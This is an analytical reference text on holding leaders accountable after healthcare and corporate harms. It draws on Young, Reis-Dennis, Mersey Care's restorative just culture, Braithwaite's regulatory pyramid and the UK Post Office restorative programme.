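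They do not all have to do the same amount. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006), the later version of the essay, adds parameters for working out what each person should do. You On AI Field Guide's *The Social Connection Model of Responsibility* lists them as power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In the vial case, the executive has the power to end the contract. Privilege concerns who benefits, so the hospital group that makes the saving should bear more of the cost of change than a patient. Anaesthetists and patients have the strongest interest in safer packaging and share some of the work, as Young thinks garment workers do in their own case. A purchasing consortium has the collective ability to demand different labels from a supplier that could ignore one hospital.

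On this view, when competition really does limit an executive, she should still make some effort to organise her rivals or press a regulator for a common standard.

Forward-looking accountability doesn't excuse people from answering for what they signed. Young keeps the liability model for wrongs with an identifiable author, and says that managers who put productivity above workers' health should answer under it. Price's contract has an author, a date and a written warning. If he said that the whole industry shares responsibility for drug packaging, he would be right, but he would not have answered for the contract. Critics think that Young's approach encourages this kind of evasion. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, for example, objects that her model plays down American voters' collective culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

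Barry and Macdonald argue in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* that Young contrasts the two models too sharply. If ten people push a boulder onto a car and any five could have done it, all ten can be liable, and blaming one does not absolve the rest. Liability can also be forward-looking. When clothing companies said they knew too little about their subcontractors to control them, campaigners replied that they should pay for systems to find out. The law already has a similar principle, due diligence, under which people must sometimes take steps to avoid harming others.

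Young's practical worry was that executives who feel blamed become indignant and look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Macdonald answer that campaigns against companies such as Nike made it easier to mobilise consumers, and gave companies at least a weak incentive to join schemes such as the Fair Labor Association. They concede that companies still cooperated poorly with one another. Their examples show that blame and cooperation can coexist, but not that blame produced more cooperation than a gentler campaign would have.

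### Does the victim need someone to blame?

A more basic objection is that a system without blame insults the people who were harmed. Reis-Dennis (2018), in *What 'Just Culture' doesn't understand about just punishment*, makes this objection to Sharpe and Dekker, and also to Marx, who would use sanctions only to deter.

Reis-Dennis starts from the idea that a hospital works because everyone in it accepts rules that restrain them. He imagines a surgeon who is supervising an operation and walks out at a crucial point to take a personal call. She enjoys the benefits of the system without sharing its burdens, and treats her colleagues and the patient as if the rules applied only to other people. If the patient is harmed, he has also lost something she had no right to take. Punishment restores equal standing between the surgeon and the others by depriving her of something she values.

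Reis-Dennis thinks punishment can do this only if it expresses resentful blame for what the surgeon did. A fine meant only to deter doesn't qualify, because the hospital would drop it without regret if it stopped working. Under forward-looking accountability, managers might simply move the surgeon to wherever she could do most good or least harm. The patient would get no acknowledgement, and the surgeon no chance to apologise or be forgiven. He thinks this disrespects the surgeon too, because it treats her as a part to manage rather than a person who can answer for her choices.

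He limits the argument to clear cases of recklessness and malice and allows for excuses, so it does not apply to the anaesthetist who picked up the wrong vial. He also leaves open whether real institutions are too biased or corrupt to punish people fairly.

The best reply is that victims can have acknowledgement without punishment. In a restorative conference, the person responsible can admit the wrong to those it harmed, then commit to repairing the harm at some personal sacrifice. Reis-Dennis partly answers this by arguing that a wrongdoer who only gives up the gain is still better off than colleagues who restrained themselves all along. By that standard, an executive who fixes the packaging during office hours on full pay has not done enough, though one who also gives up a bonus and faces the family might have.

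The reply succeeds only if someone says plainly what the person did wrong. Sharpe's forward-looking accountability does not require that, so Reis-Dennis is right about a system that has no other form of accountability. He is less convincing on the need for punishment, partly because he offers no evidence about what victims want. The parents in Dekker's story asked what the hospital was doing for their obstetrician, though other bereaved parents might well have wanted him dismissed.

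His objection is in some ways stronger against leaders than against nurses. He also imagines a nurse who skips handwashing in certain rooms because he dislikes the smell of the soap. That nurse gains a little comfort, while Price meets a savings target and perhaps earns a bonus as patients bear the risk. Price also enforces rules on other people, so he shows more contempt by disregarding a warning than the nurse does by skipping handwashing. If the hospital disciplined the nurse but asked Price only for an improvement plan, it would insult the nurse as well as the patient. The reckless practitioner who quietly moves to another post also sounds more like a departing executive than a nurse with a suspended licence.

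But the objection applies to fewer of a leader's decisions. Reis-Dennis is concerned with people who knowingly violate shared rules or principles without a good excuse, and most executive decisions break no rule. Okafor chose between two dangers and recorded why. When a consortium, a finance committee and a board have all approved a contract, it is also unclear whom the patient's family should resent. The objection is strongest when an executive was clearly reckless, and an improvement plan alone is then not an adequate response.

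### A promise that nobody enforces

Suppose Price's board decides to concentrate on repair. Price promises to review how the group buys drugs and to report in the spring. In the spring he announces a second, wider review instead of reporting. Nobody makes him answer for the missed deadline, because the anaesthetists work for him, the family has accepted a settlement, and the newspapers have stopped covering the story.

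Woods describes a double bind in which people face sanctions for results they have too little authority to control. Price, by contrast, has authority over the contract and faces no sanction for leaving it in place.

Two disasters in February 2003 led Woods to ask how outsiders can tell whether an organisation has changed. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, an independent board published a detailed account of NASA's failings, and NASA began widespread reforms. That same month, a 17-year-old girl died after mistakes in a transplant at Duke University Hospital. The public learned of the hospital's failings mostly from its own press releases and from news reports. Woods did not accuse Duke of breaking its promises, but he asked who would monitor its changes over time and whether press releases could restore trust. He was unsure whether the reforms would last even at NASA, so a good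 investigation does not by itself ensure that anyone follows it through.

### Five conditions

Sharpe, Dekker and Young offer no test for whether a forward-looking duty binds the person who accepts it. The five conditions below are this reference's own, not an established standard. Each one rules out a way Price could fail without having to answer for it.

1. A named person. If the duty belongs to "the organisation", every manager can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The person also needs enough authority and money to do the job, or the board could name a junior safety officer and leave her in Woods's double bind. If the person leaves, a named successor takes over.
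2. A defined duty. An outsider must be able to tell whether the person has done it. "Improve our safety culture" fails because almost any activity would count. The duty should mainly be an action within the person's control, since a promise that no patient will ever suffer a drug mix-up depends partly on luck.
3. A date. Without one, the work is never late.
4. An outside check. Someone who does not answer to the named person inspects the result directly and does not rely on that person's account of it.
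5. A consequence for failure. If the person misses the date without a good excuse, something follows that they would rather avoid. Otherwise they can simply set a new date.

A duty can meet the conditions for binding someone and still not be worth having. Leaders who expect outsiders to judge their promises by these conditions may promise small things they are sure to deliver, such as dividers for the drawers, and avoid harder ones. The people at risk should therefore have a say in choosing the duty. In the vial case, the anaesthetists would know whether dividers were enough.

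### Two pledges

Imagine two statements that Price's hospital group might issue after the death. This is the vague one:

"We are deeply sorry. Patient safety is our highest priority, and we will strengthen our purchasing processes to make sure that lessons are learned."

This is the specific one:

"By 31 March, Mr Price, our chief operating officer, will replace the look-alike vials in every operating theatre with vials that have different labels and caps. In April, the health regulator will inspect every theatre without notice and publish its findings. If any theatre still stocks the old vials and Mr Price has no good excuse, he will lose this year's bonus and, if the family wishes, explain the failure to them in person."

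| Condition | Vague pledge | Specific pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | "We" | Price, who controls purchasing |
| Defined duty | Stronger "processes", which could mean a new form | Different labels and caps in every theatre |
| Date | None | 31 March |
| Outside check | None | Unannounced inspection, with published results |
| Consequence for failure | None | Loss of bonus and an explanation to the family |

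The vague pledge meets none of the conditions. It may be sincere, and the group may make real improvements, but nobody could show that the group had broken its word. The same test applies to other organisations, including AI developers that publish safety pledges.

The specific pledge meets all five, but its consequence is the weakest part. The board controls the bonus and set the savings target, so it has a motive to accept a poor excuse. Publishing the inspection results puts some pressure on the board, although the clothing campaigns suggest public pressure on companies may achieve only a little. The pledge would be harder to escape if the regulator judged the excuse, or if a statute had already fixed the duty and the penalty.

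### When the date passes

Suppose the inspectors find the old vials in two theatres. The board then has to ask what Price did, what he could have done and whether he has a good excuse. These questions are about the past, and the answers may cost him money. So the fifth condition brings back some of the backward-looking accountability that Sharpe and Dekker wanted to move away from. But without that condition, the duty would depend entirely on Price's goodwill.

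The inquiry is still much easier to conduct fairly than one into the original purchase. Price accepted the duty in advance and knew how the inspectors would check it. There is less room for hindsight bias because the question is whether the vials are in the theatre, not how likely a death once seemed. The inquiry can also begin before anyone is hurt. The board mainly has to judge the excuse, and it can check much of that against dated records. Price has a good excuse if he ordered the new vials in January and a fire closed the factory, but probably not if he ordered them on 29 March.

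Reis-Dennis's argument also fits a missed duty better than it fits many executive decisions. Price knew what he had promised, and other people relied on him. If he ignored the promise, the board can blame him for that without first deciding whether the purchase was reckless.

A penalty might tempt Price to hide a delay. The board could borrow from the US reporting scheme for pilots and promise a lighter consequence if Price warns it in February that he will miss the date, explains why and has the two drugs stored separately in the meantime. It should not offer this leniency for a delay that the inspectors discover themselves.

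If every old vial is gone by 31 March, Price has kept his promise about the packaging. He still hasn't explained to the family why he signed the contract without asking for an estimate of the risk, or why he told the pharmacist to telephone.

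## What did Mersey Care change, and did it reach managers?

Price still owes the family an explanation, and restorative just culture is meant to give people like him an occasion to provide one. Mersey Care, an NHS trust that runs mental health and community services around Liverpool, has used this approach since 2016 and is probably the best-known example in healthcare. Its staff now face far fewer disciplinary cases, but it is much harder to find a manager there who has had to account for a decision as Price should.

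### Discipline before 2016

In 2014 the trust was disciplining many staff, and it first tried to do so better and faster. About 4 per cent of staff faced disciplinary action every year, according to *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview published by MiP, a union for health service managers. More than half of the investigations found no case to answer. Even staff who were cleared had often been suspended for long periods, and some returned to rumours and stalled careers.

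Oates became the trust's workforce director in January 2015 and noticed that staff regularly lied in disciplinary hearings. Personnel managers usually learn that a lie ends the employment relationship, but she came to think staff lied because they did not expect a fair hearing.

Mersey Care's board learned partly by accident that blame was a problem. It had set ambitions such as zero suicides and zero medication errors, and staff replied that they would like a similar goal for blame. *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture*, a 2022 talk by Rafferty and Oates, described group work with about 400 senior leaders on what stood in the way of openness. Half of the senior clinicians mentioned fear, blame, shame or dismissal, so the fear extended well above the ward. Joe Rafferty, the chief executive, added that another health organisation had run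 the same exercise with a very similar result, but its board had decided that this was only a matter of perception.

### What the trust changed

Mersey Care and its unions began with a pilot in the Secure Division. The main evaluation, by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture: a Study of the Practical and Economic Effects*, lists the changes that followed over 18 months:

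- Restorative conversations between everyone involved in an incident replaced investigations of the supposed offender. The trust also gave other staff the facts sooner, to stop rumours.
- The trust froze suspensions except where there was evidence of a threat.
- It removed judgemental language from its personnel policies and wrote a new policy on supporting colleagues. Kaur and colleagues still found judgemental language throughout its documents.
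- Volunteers became "ambassadors" for the new approach at the trust's many sites. Many had been through an incident themselves.
- Reviews after an incident took place within 72 hours instead of five working days, and counsellors could meet whole teams after a serious one.

The pilot started with a decision tree, which Oates and the unions soon replaced with a set of principles that left more to the judgement of personnel staff. But staff, unions and managers wanted a framework, and in 2019 Mersey Care introduced a four-step process, set out in its *Supporting Just and Learning Culture* (2020).

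The first step is an event that harmed someone or could have. In the second step, a manager makes the situation safe, asks the three restorative questions and finds out why people's actions made sense to them. If that resolves the matter, the manager skips to the fourth step and checks whether the parties have faced what happened, whether they are recovering, whether the employee is back at work and what the organisation has learned.

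The third step, the "gateway", is for cases that remain unsettled. Its questions about rules, peers, training and supervision closely follow the old NHS guide, and the trust investigates an individual only if every applicable answer goes against them. Mersey Care therefore kept the culpability algorithm but placed it after the restorative questions, so most cases should never reach it. In October 2024, *Mersey Care's Journey to Restorative Just Culture* (Rafferty, 2024) reported that the trust was recasting the process as "restorative guidance".

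### What the evaluation measured

Kaur and colleagues spent nine days at the trust immediately after the 18 months, with full access to its accounts and policies. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37 (44 per cent). Part of that fall came directly from the policy of freezing suspensions. The figures show that managers followed the policy, but not whether they were right to drop the cases they did.

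Reports of adverse events rose by between 7 and 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues assumed that the actual number of incidents stayed about the same, and took the rise as a sign of trust. That is plausible, but the period begins two years before the new approach did. Staff turnover also started falling before the new approach, in early 2015, and Mersey Care was also taking part in a national retention programme.

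Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year in 2014 and 2015 to 378 in the next two years. The trust had recently advertised its support services more heavily. More people may have felt able to ask for help, or more may have needed it, although fewer came about bullying, formal procedures or trauma. Sickness absence fell and then rose more slowly than before. Kaur and colleagues estimated the reduction at half a percentage point at first and one point by 2017.

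### The £2.5 million

The best-known result is the estimated benefit of £2.5 million a year. Kaur and colleagues added £4 million a year in lower salary costs to about £1 million in lower legal and termination costs, then attributed half of the total to the new culture. They call that share conservative, but nothing in the data supports choosing half rather than a tenth or nine-tenths.

The £4 million does not match their own cost table. After corrections for inflation and acquisitions, the table gives these salary costs:

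| Financial year | Salary costs |
|---|---|
| 2014/15 | £157 million |
| 2015/16 | £157 million |
| 2016/17 | £143 million |
| 2017/18 | £154 million |

The average for the last two years is £148.5 million, £8.5 million below the average for the first two. Kaur and colleagues round the difference to £9 million and then restate it as £4 million a year. They do not explain this step, but they probably divided by two because each average covers two years. That would be a mistake, since an average of annual costs is already an annual figure. Their method would give a benefit of £4.75 million if they used £8.5 million a year.

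The larger number is no more believable, though. Most of the fall comes from 2016/17, when the trust was still introducing the changes. A year later, salaries were only £3 million below their old level, whereas a change of culture should save more as it takes hold. The same method gives £2 million on the 2017/18 figures alone, so the published estimate is not far off, perhaps by coincidence.

The savings with an identifiable cause are smaller still. Kaur and colleagues attribute about £50,000 a year to fewer suspensions on full pay and roughly £110,000 to less sickness. The rest of the £4 million, more than £3.8 million, is attributed to general productivity, which they did not measure. Legal costs fell by £270,000 and termination costs by about £700,000, and fewer disciplinary cases could more plausibly have contributed to both. These four savings total about £1.1 million.

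### Who evaluated whom

There was no comparison trust, so nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. The interviewees were mostly senior, including the chief executive, the workforce director and her deputy, the heads of finance and wellbeing, and a deputy medical director. The main person speaking for other staff was the chair of the staff side, who represents the unions. Kaur and colleagues concede that interviews with frontline staff would have been valuable, but argue that the managers' view was "equally valuable".

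Rafferty and Oates, the executives who led the change, are two of the paper's five authors, and Dekker, whose ideas the trust adopted, is another. The paper states that the researchers had no role in putting the new culture into practice. That cannot be true of Rafferty and Oates, and it seems to conflict with the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's account that Dekker agreed to help the trust design its pilot. The case counts may well be accurate, but the explanations for them need support from someone with less at stake.

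The trust's claims have grown since. Oates made some of them in a good-practice submission to the NHS, *Workforce Race Equality Standard (WRES)*, and others appeared in FE News (2020), in an announcement of a training course the trust runs with Northumbria University.

| Source | Fall in cases | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | 44 per cent, in two units | £2.5 million a year, half of the total by assumption |
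| MiP | From about 4 per cent of staff a year to about 0.5 per cent | £2.5 million a year |
| Oates | Investigations down 54 per cent in two years | £1.7 million on suspensions and cover for absent staff |
| FE News | Investigations down 85 per cent, suspensions down 95 per cent | "Significant" |
| Rafferty | 1,972 investigations "avoided" from 2016 to 2023 | None given |

The £2.5 million figure is now quoted without its original caveat. The £1.7 million is hard to reconcile with the £50,000 a year that the evaluation found for suspensions on full pay, although cover for absent staff is expensive and Oates does not say how many years she counted. Rafferty's figure of 1,972 depends on how many investigations the trust would otherwise have opened, including in organisations it took over after 2016, and he does not explain how he estimated that number.

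Those takeovers also affect the percentages, because the 4 per cent was of the old workforce and the 0.5 per cent is of the enlarged one. But if the number of investigations fell by 85 per cent while the workforce more than doubled, as the trust claims, growth cannot explain the fall. Mersey Care almost certainly disciplines far fewer people than it did. Rafferty and Oates say that harm has decreased as reporting has increased, but the evaluation did not measure harm to patients, so it cannot show whether they are safer.

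### What it asked of managers

Managers became responsible for leading the four-step process. Oates commissioned training for them, personnel staff and union representatives. Mersey Care describes its courses on the process and on restorative conversations as "available" to managers and leaders, which suggests that attendance is optional. The trust also changed line managers' appraisals to stress their responsibility for their teams' wellbeing. According to NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care*, the trust had started to include just culture in the leadership skills it looks for when hiring and evaluating people.

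Appraisal and hiring could affect a manager's career, but the trust has not published how often they did. NHS England noted that some parts of the organisation embraced the approach more than others. Kaur and colleagues named the involvement of middle managers as an obstacle but did not investigate it.

All these duties concern how a manager treats an employee after something has gone wrong. The process offers much less when a manager's own decision helped to cause what went wrong. The gateway's question about supervision includes whether the supervisor knew how staff really did the work and failed to act. If so, this counts in the employee's favour and can end the case against them, but the guide does not then take the supervisor through the four steps.

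If Price's hospital group used this process after the death in the operating theatre, the anaesthetist's manager would lead it. The manager would ask what the anaesthetist and the family needed, and would almost certainly clear him. The look-alike vials would come up in the fourth step, as organisational learning, and Price might hear about them in a report. One question in the guide is whose obligation it is to meet each need, and the example answers include "management", so someone could give Price a task. But the guide provides no outside check and no consequence if he fails, so it does not meet all five conditions for a binding duty. Because line managers lead the process, the chief executive could take Price through it and the chair could take the chief executive, but no one could take the board through it, since a board has no line manager.

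The evaluation, the trust's guide and its executives' published talks and interviews describe no case in which a decision by a manager or the board went through the restorative process. Such cases may have gone unpublished, because personnel matters are usually confidential. The published figures on discipline do not separate managers from other staff, so they cannot show whether managers were investigated less often than others or benefited from the same leniency.

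The trust came closest to reaching managers in April 2018, when it released a film in which staff described what its disciplinary process had done to them. Senior people had run that process, and they openly acknowledged its effects. Oates told MiP that she had not believed this was going on in her organisation, and that people may know less about how their procedures work as they become more senior. Some people told her they could not believe she had washed the trust's dirty linen in public.

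However, this was an admission by the institution, and it was limited because Oates decided not to apply the new approach to old cases: "We're not reinvestigating the past; we have to draw a line." There were good reasons for this, since the trust had many old cases and the managers who opened them were mostly following the policy of the day. But it meant that a nurse suspended for months before an investigator cleared her could hear the trust acknowledge the harm without learning who had kept her at home, or why. Rafferty raised a difficulty for leaders in a set of slides, asking whether calling for a new way of working meant admitting that they had harmed people under the old one.

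### The Gold Coast

A mental health service in Queensland adopted a similar framework in late 2018, and its evaluators did survey frontline staff. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences and quality* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys from 2017 and 2019, each with about 300 responses from roughly half the workforce. The share of staff who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25 to 40 per cent, and the share who feared disciplinary action fell from 35 to 27 per cent. This study also had no comparison service, and most of its authors worked for the service they were evaluating. It is still better evidence of what staff felt than anything in the Mersey Care paper.

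Turner and colleagues also examined what the service's incident reviews recommended, which gives some idea of who had to change. They compared 72 recommendations from 39 incidents before the new framework with 75 from 19 incidents after it. Auditors rated a recommendation weak if it relied on individual behaviour, as new procedures and warnings do, and strong if it, for example, simplified a process or improved clinical governance. The weak share fell from 73 to 61 per cent, so most recommendations still depended on staff behaving differently. Only 8 per cent of the later recommendations were strong.

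Turner and colleagues reply that the scale undervalues useful measures such as better teamwork and contact with families. The comparison is also uneven, because suicides made up 87 per cent of the incidents in the first period and 42 per cent in the second, when the service had begun to review more near misses and suicide attempts.

Almost every recommendation named a single position responsible for it and a deadline, both before and after the reform. The bigger change was in the share with a plan to check whether anyone had carried out the recommendation, which rose from 65 to 96 per cent. Turner and colleagues do not report how senior the responsible positions were, or what happened when a deadline passed. They did not measure families' views, and they acknowledge that their study offers "little insight" into what leaders did.

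### A commander with nothing to lose

A study of the Royal Netherlands Air Force looks more closely at leaders, but it covers only one episode. For *Helden zonder schurken* ("Heroes without villains"), Boskeljon-Horst, van Baarle and Snoek (2024) interviewed 29 people about a safety standdown, a day on which a unit stops work to discuss safety. An airman had broken limits three times in quick succession during an operation in 2019. His commander sent him home, talked it through with him and considered the matter closed. But others had received formal sanctions for similar conduct, and people in the unit complained that he had got off lightly.

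At the standdown, another man spoke first. He had received the wrong ammunition for a training exercise and gone ahead without telling his superior. He used slides to explain the pressure he had been under. The audience wanted to know whether he had known the rule and whether he cared. During the coffee break, some of his colleagues said they would think twice before telling such a story themselves.

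Then the airman stood close to the audience and talked without notes for 45 minutes about his background, his weaknesses and his regret at losing their trust. One of the most experienced people in the room thanked him and said it could have happened to any of them. The gossip stopped, and he gave up his plan to leave the air force. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the day achieved only partial restoration, and that it did so by chance.

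In their interviews, the pressure on leaders to punish comes from superiors, especially once the media or politicians take an interest, and from colleagues, who see a restorative commander as soft. One officer believed this reputation had held back his career. The commander in this case had asked his superiors to let him settle the matter himself. He had also been told he would not rise any further, so he had no promotion to lose.

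Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues argue that the people who create the conditions for an incident should also answer for those conditions. They ask how an organisation can expect sincere remorse from an employee if it ignores its leaders' part in the incident. Yet in their account of the standdown, nobody who had put pressure on the ammunition exercise speaks.

A management decision did come before a restorative meeting in one of the seven cases that Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues compared in their other 2024 study. The radio system that air traffic controllers used to talk to pilots had begun to fail completely while aircraft were in the air. The controllers asked for traffic to stop, but the organisation only reduced it. The controllers kept working, afraid of an accident they expected to be blamed for, and they still resented senior management after the system was working again. The study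 does not record whether any senior manager attended the meeting.

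## Can restorative justice work on corporations and their leaders?

Attendance was voluntary for the senior managers in the air traffic case, and Mersey Care also chose to undertake its process. John Braithwaite, a criminologist at the Australian National University, has worked since the 1980s on restorative processes for companies that break the law, in which a regulator can penalise a company that refuses to take part. These processes have given victims compensation and a hearing, and have led to some changes in how companies operate. There is much less evidence that they make the most senior people answer for their own decisions, and very little on whether companies reoffend less afterwards.

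### Shame with a way back

In *The Evolution of Restorative Justice*, Braithwaite contrasts two ways of disapproving of a crime. Stigmatisation treats the offender as an evil person and makes them an outcast. Reintegrative shaming strongly condemns the act but treats the person as essentially good. He argues that reintegrative shaming reduces crime, while stigmatisation increases it because outcasts seek out other outcasts.

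His example is Hiroshi, a composite of several teenagers he has seen, who robs a woman in Tokyo. A facilitator brings Hiroshi together with the victim, her daughter, his uncle, his sister and his old hockey coach. Hiroshi is unmoved by his uncle's anger, and he sneers when he hears that the victim is now afraid to go out alone. He softens only when his sister, who suffered the same abuse at home, speaks to him affectionately. He then apologises, and the coach offers him work so he can repay the money.

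Braithwaite assembled the story, so it explains the theory but is not evidence for it. It suggests that shame works when it comes from someone whose good opinion the offender wants. For an executive like Price, that may be a fellow director or his own daughter. He would probably sneer, as Hiroshi did, at a regulator who seated him between two lawyers. Braithwaite says he drew the theory partly from what he saw as effective restorative regulation of companies in Asia and the West, so it was never only about teenagers.

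Some victims want more shaming than this. Tracey Walsh, a business manager at an Aboriginal co-operative in Victoria, gave evidence to an Australian royal commission about how insurers had treated her, but its final report did not mention her case. "There still needs to be naming and shaming," she said in The New Daily's *Recommendations don’t go far enough, victims say* (2019). Braithwaite's theory allows a regulator to name an executive as long as it leaves that person a way back, which newspapers may not do.

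### The regulatory pyramid

Some companies feel no shame, so Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres placed persuasion within a larger scheme, which they called responsive regulation, in a 1992 book. It arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid, with the cheapest and most frequently used at the base. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes the usual steps, which would look roughly like this if a health regulator found the look-alike vials in Price's hospitals:

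1. Persuasion and repair. The regulator explains the danger and asks the hospital group to put it right. It could also bring Price together with the patient's family and the anaesthetists to agree on what the group will do. *Restorative justice and responsive regulation* recommends restorative justice as the first choice at this level.
2. Warning. If the group refuses, or agrees and does nothing, the regulator sends a formal letter stating what will happen next.
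3. Penalty. If the vials are still there, the regulator seeks a civil penalty, and then a criminal one.
4. Loss of licence. If penalties fail too, the regulator stops the group from operating.

The company's response determines the next step. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite says regulators should by default use the lower levels until those fail. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the model "tit-for-tat" because the regulator meets resistance with coercion and cooperation with persuasion. If Price replaced the vials after the warning, the regulator would go back to persuasion.

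Companies cooperate with persuasion at the base of the regulatory pyramid partly because they know about the sanctions at the top. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Braithwaite writes that taxpayers who know a tax authority has coercive powers will generally comply with persuasion and education, provided the authority is legitimate. This approach is much weaker if nobody believes the regulator will escalate. A regulator can hardly close the only hospital in a city, and Price would know that. The regulator would need a threat it could carry out, such as closing one operating theatre or barring one executive.

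Braithwaite cites Australia's aged care regulator as one that stayed near the base of the regulatory pyramid. About 90 per cent of Australia's aged care homes had no Covid-19 deaths in 2020, and *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022) reports that those homes complied with their infection control duties. The few homes with many deaths had mostly ignored theirs. Australia prosecuted none of the companies, and Braithwaite thought it was perhaps worse that nobody debated whether to prosecute them.

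Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they regulate. Braithwaite proposes giving a third party, such as a consumer group or a union, a place in the process. He argues that without one, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

### Making the company find who was responsible

A regulator that climbs the pyramid may still punish only the company. In *Corporations, Crime, and Accountability* (1993), the Australian lawyer Brent Fisse and Braithwaite examined two related failures: prosecutors rarely charge individuals for corporate crimes, and nothing ensures that a convicted company disciplines those responsible. Fisse and Braithwaite proposed an "accountability model" in which the courts use the company's own disciplinary system.

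Suppose a court convicts Price's hospital group of a safety offence over the vials. Under the model, the group would have to find out who was responsible, discipline them and account to the court for what it had done. It is better placed than the police to find out who was responsible, because it knows who attended which meeting and who received the pharmacist's letter. The court would then judge the group's response. If the group had disciplined only the anaesthetist, the court could reject its account and impose a heavier penalty. The group would be at fault for its response, which Fisse calls "reactive fault", as well as for the original offence.

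Braithwaite later broadened the principle, arguing that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including the board, the executives, the division concerned and outsiders such as auditors, though mostly without criminal punishment. Some settlements already work this way. A prosecutor may suspend charges while a company meets conditions that can include dismissing, reassigning or disciplining the executives responsible. One corporate leader told Fisse and Braithwaite that directors could be a chief executive's "pet rocks". The threat of prosecuting the company gives them a reason to act against a chief executive they would otherwise protect.

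A company asked to find culprits may blame junior employees. Laufer (2019), in *Progressive Corporate Criminal Law*, calls the 1993 book an early and prescient call for individual liability, but he has also written about the perverse effects of pushing liability down the hierarchy. In *Sexual Assault, Corporate Crime and Restorative Practices* (2020), Braithwaite writes that the person convicted of a corporate crime is often an innocent junior scapegoat, or even a "Vice President Responsible for Going to Jail" whom the company pays to take the blame. The model therefore depends on judges who will ask who approved the contract and send back an account that covers only what happened in the operating theatre.

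It also needs an offence. If Price broke no law when he signed, no court would ever order the group to examine his decision.

### Colonial Mutual Life

The best-known restorative case against a company dates from the 1990s, when Braithwaite was a part-time commissioner at Australia's Trade Practices Commission, the consumer and competition regulator. Several insurers were accused of selling useless policies. One had targeted Aboriginal communities and taken its premiums directly from customers' welfare payments. Australian National University's *Restoring the focus* describes the case without naming the insurer, which is usually identified as Colonial Mutual Life.

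Company officials took part in restorative conferences with the victims, local Aboriginal community councils and regulators instead of going to court. Braithwaite recalls that people from remote communities relished the power to demand compensation and reform from "white men in white shirts". The executives then met insurance regulators, industry associations and others. The company agreed to investigate itself and compensate 2,000 policyholders. Eighty of its officials lost their jobs, and it introduced new internal controls. The authorities also changed several regulations.

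A fine would probably have achieved less, because the money would have gone to the government rather than the policyholders, and it might not have led to anyone losing their job. The company's investigation of itself also resembles the accountability model, except that a regulator takes the place of the court.

But the account comes from Braithwaite, who worked for the regulator, and it does not give the ranks of the 80 officials. If most of them sold policies door to door, the company pushed the blame downwards, as Laufer would fear. If the 80 included the managers who designed the sales targets, this is one of the strongest examples of restorative justice reaching the blunt end.

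In 2019 The Colonial Mutual Life Assurance Society, by then owned by Commonwealth Bank and trading as CommInsure, pleaded guilty to 87 counts of offering insurance in unlawful, unsolicited telephone calls. The court fined it A$700,000, out of a possible A$1.85 million, according to CompliNEWS's *CommInsure has been fined $700,000 in Australia for consumer protection failings*. The company also expected to refund more than A$12 million to about 30,000 customers. The New Daily's *Commonwealth Bank to refund $12m after admitting to criminal breaches* (2019) reports that customers cancelled almost half the policies sold in 2012/13 within six months.

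This does not prove that the conferences failed. About two decades had passed, the company had a new owner, and ASIC, the financial regulator, says that an outside telemarketing firm made the calls. Few of the executives who had faced the policyholders were likely still there. What they learned would have lasted only if the company had built it into its controls, and controls designed for one kind of selling may not cover another.

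### Listening to people injured by surgical mesh

New Zealand used a restorative process to address harm from surgical mesh, for which there was no single culprit. Surgeons implant mesh to support weakened tissue, but some patients suffered chronic pain, infection and erosion of the mesh into their bodies. Some could no longer walk unaided. In June 2019 the Ministry of Health began a process to hear from them and clarify its own responsibilities and those of the wider health sector. The chief medical officer, the chief nursing officer and their principal adviser designed it with the patients' group Mesh Down Under and restorative justice specialists at Victoria University of Wellington (New Zealand Ministry of Health, 2019).

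Between August and October, more than 600 injured people told their stories at 32 forums or through an online database, according to Scoop's *Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh*. The forums included restorative circles, in which participants take turns to speak. The organisers then moved on to planning, and the process produced 19 actions.

*Healing after harm* (Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall, 2020) evaluated the experiences of 230 participants. Most said the process preserved their dignity and validated their experience, and that people communicated with them respectfully. The evaluation also found that hearing about the injuries inspired those responsible to work together on repair and prevention.

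The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh* (2021) acknowledges that participants were largely unaware of progress on the 19 actions, and the NZ Herald reported their concern that the listening had not led to action to protect others. Mesh Down Under fully supported the process, but in Scoop's *Surgical Mesh Restorative Justice Report Finally Released* it pointed to the patients' complaints about a lack of accountability.

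The evaluators worked at the university centre that had helped to design the process, and they heard from well under half of the participants. Those who had a bad experience may have been less willing to talk to them. Even so, the evaluation reports a failure that its sponsor would not have wanted. The patients got a hearing, but they could not tell whether actions had been carried out, so they could not hold the people responsible to them.

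### The Post Office programme

The British Post Office's restorative programme faces a harder test because the organisation prosecuted many of the people it now hopes to meet. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. Roch Valley Radio's *Significant step in establishing national restorative justice programme for Post Office victims* reports that Horizon's data led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 postmasters for theft and false accounting. Many others went into debt to cover these shortfalls, and some lost their homes.

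The Department for Business and Trade, Fujitsu and the state-owned Post Office commissioned the independent Restorative Justice Council to design the programme. The council first collected the views of 145 affected people and published them on 31 October 2025. A pilot, which included a telephone helpline, ran until March 2026 and involved more than 250 people. The long-term programme was to begin in April 2026 and run for an initial five years, according to Post Office's *Restorative justice*.

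The programme is open to people, including postmasters' children, who were affected by Horizon or by Capture, another Post Office IT system. They can meet representatives of the three organisations with a facilitator from the Council, or meet one another. The plans also cover mental health support and family counselling. The BBC's *Post Office justice measures could include special stamp for victims* reports that postmasters suggested a commemorative stamp to raise money for education and other causes.

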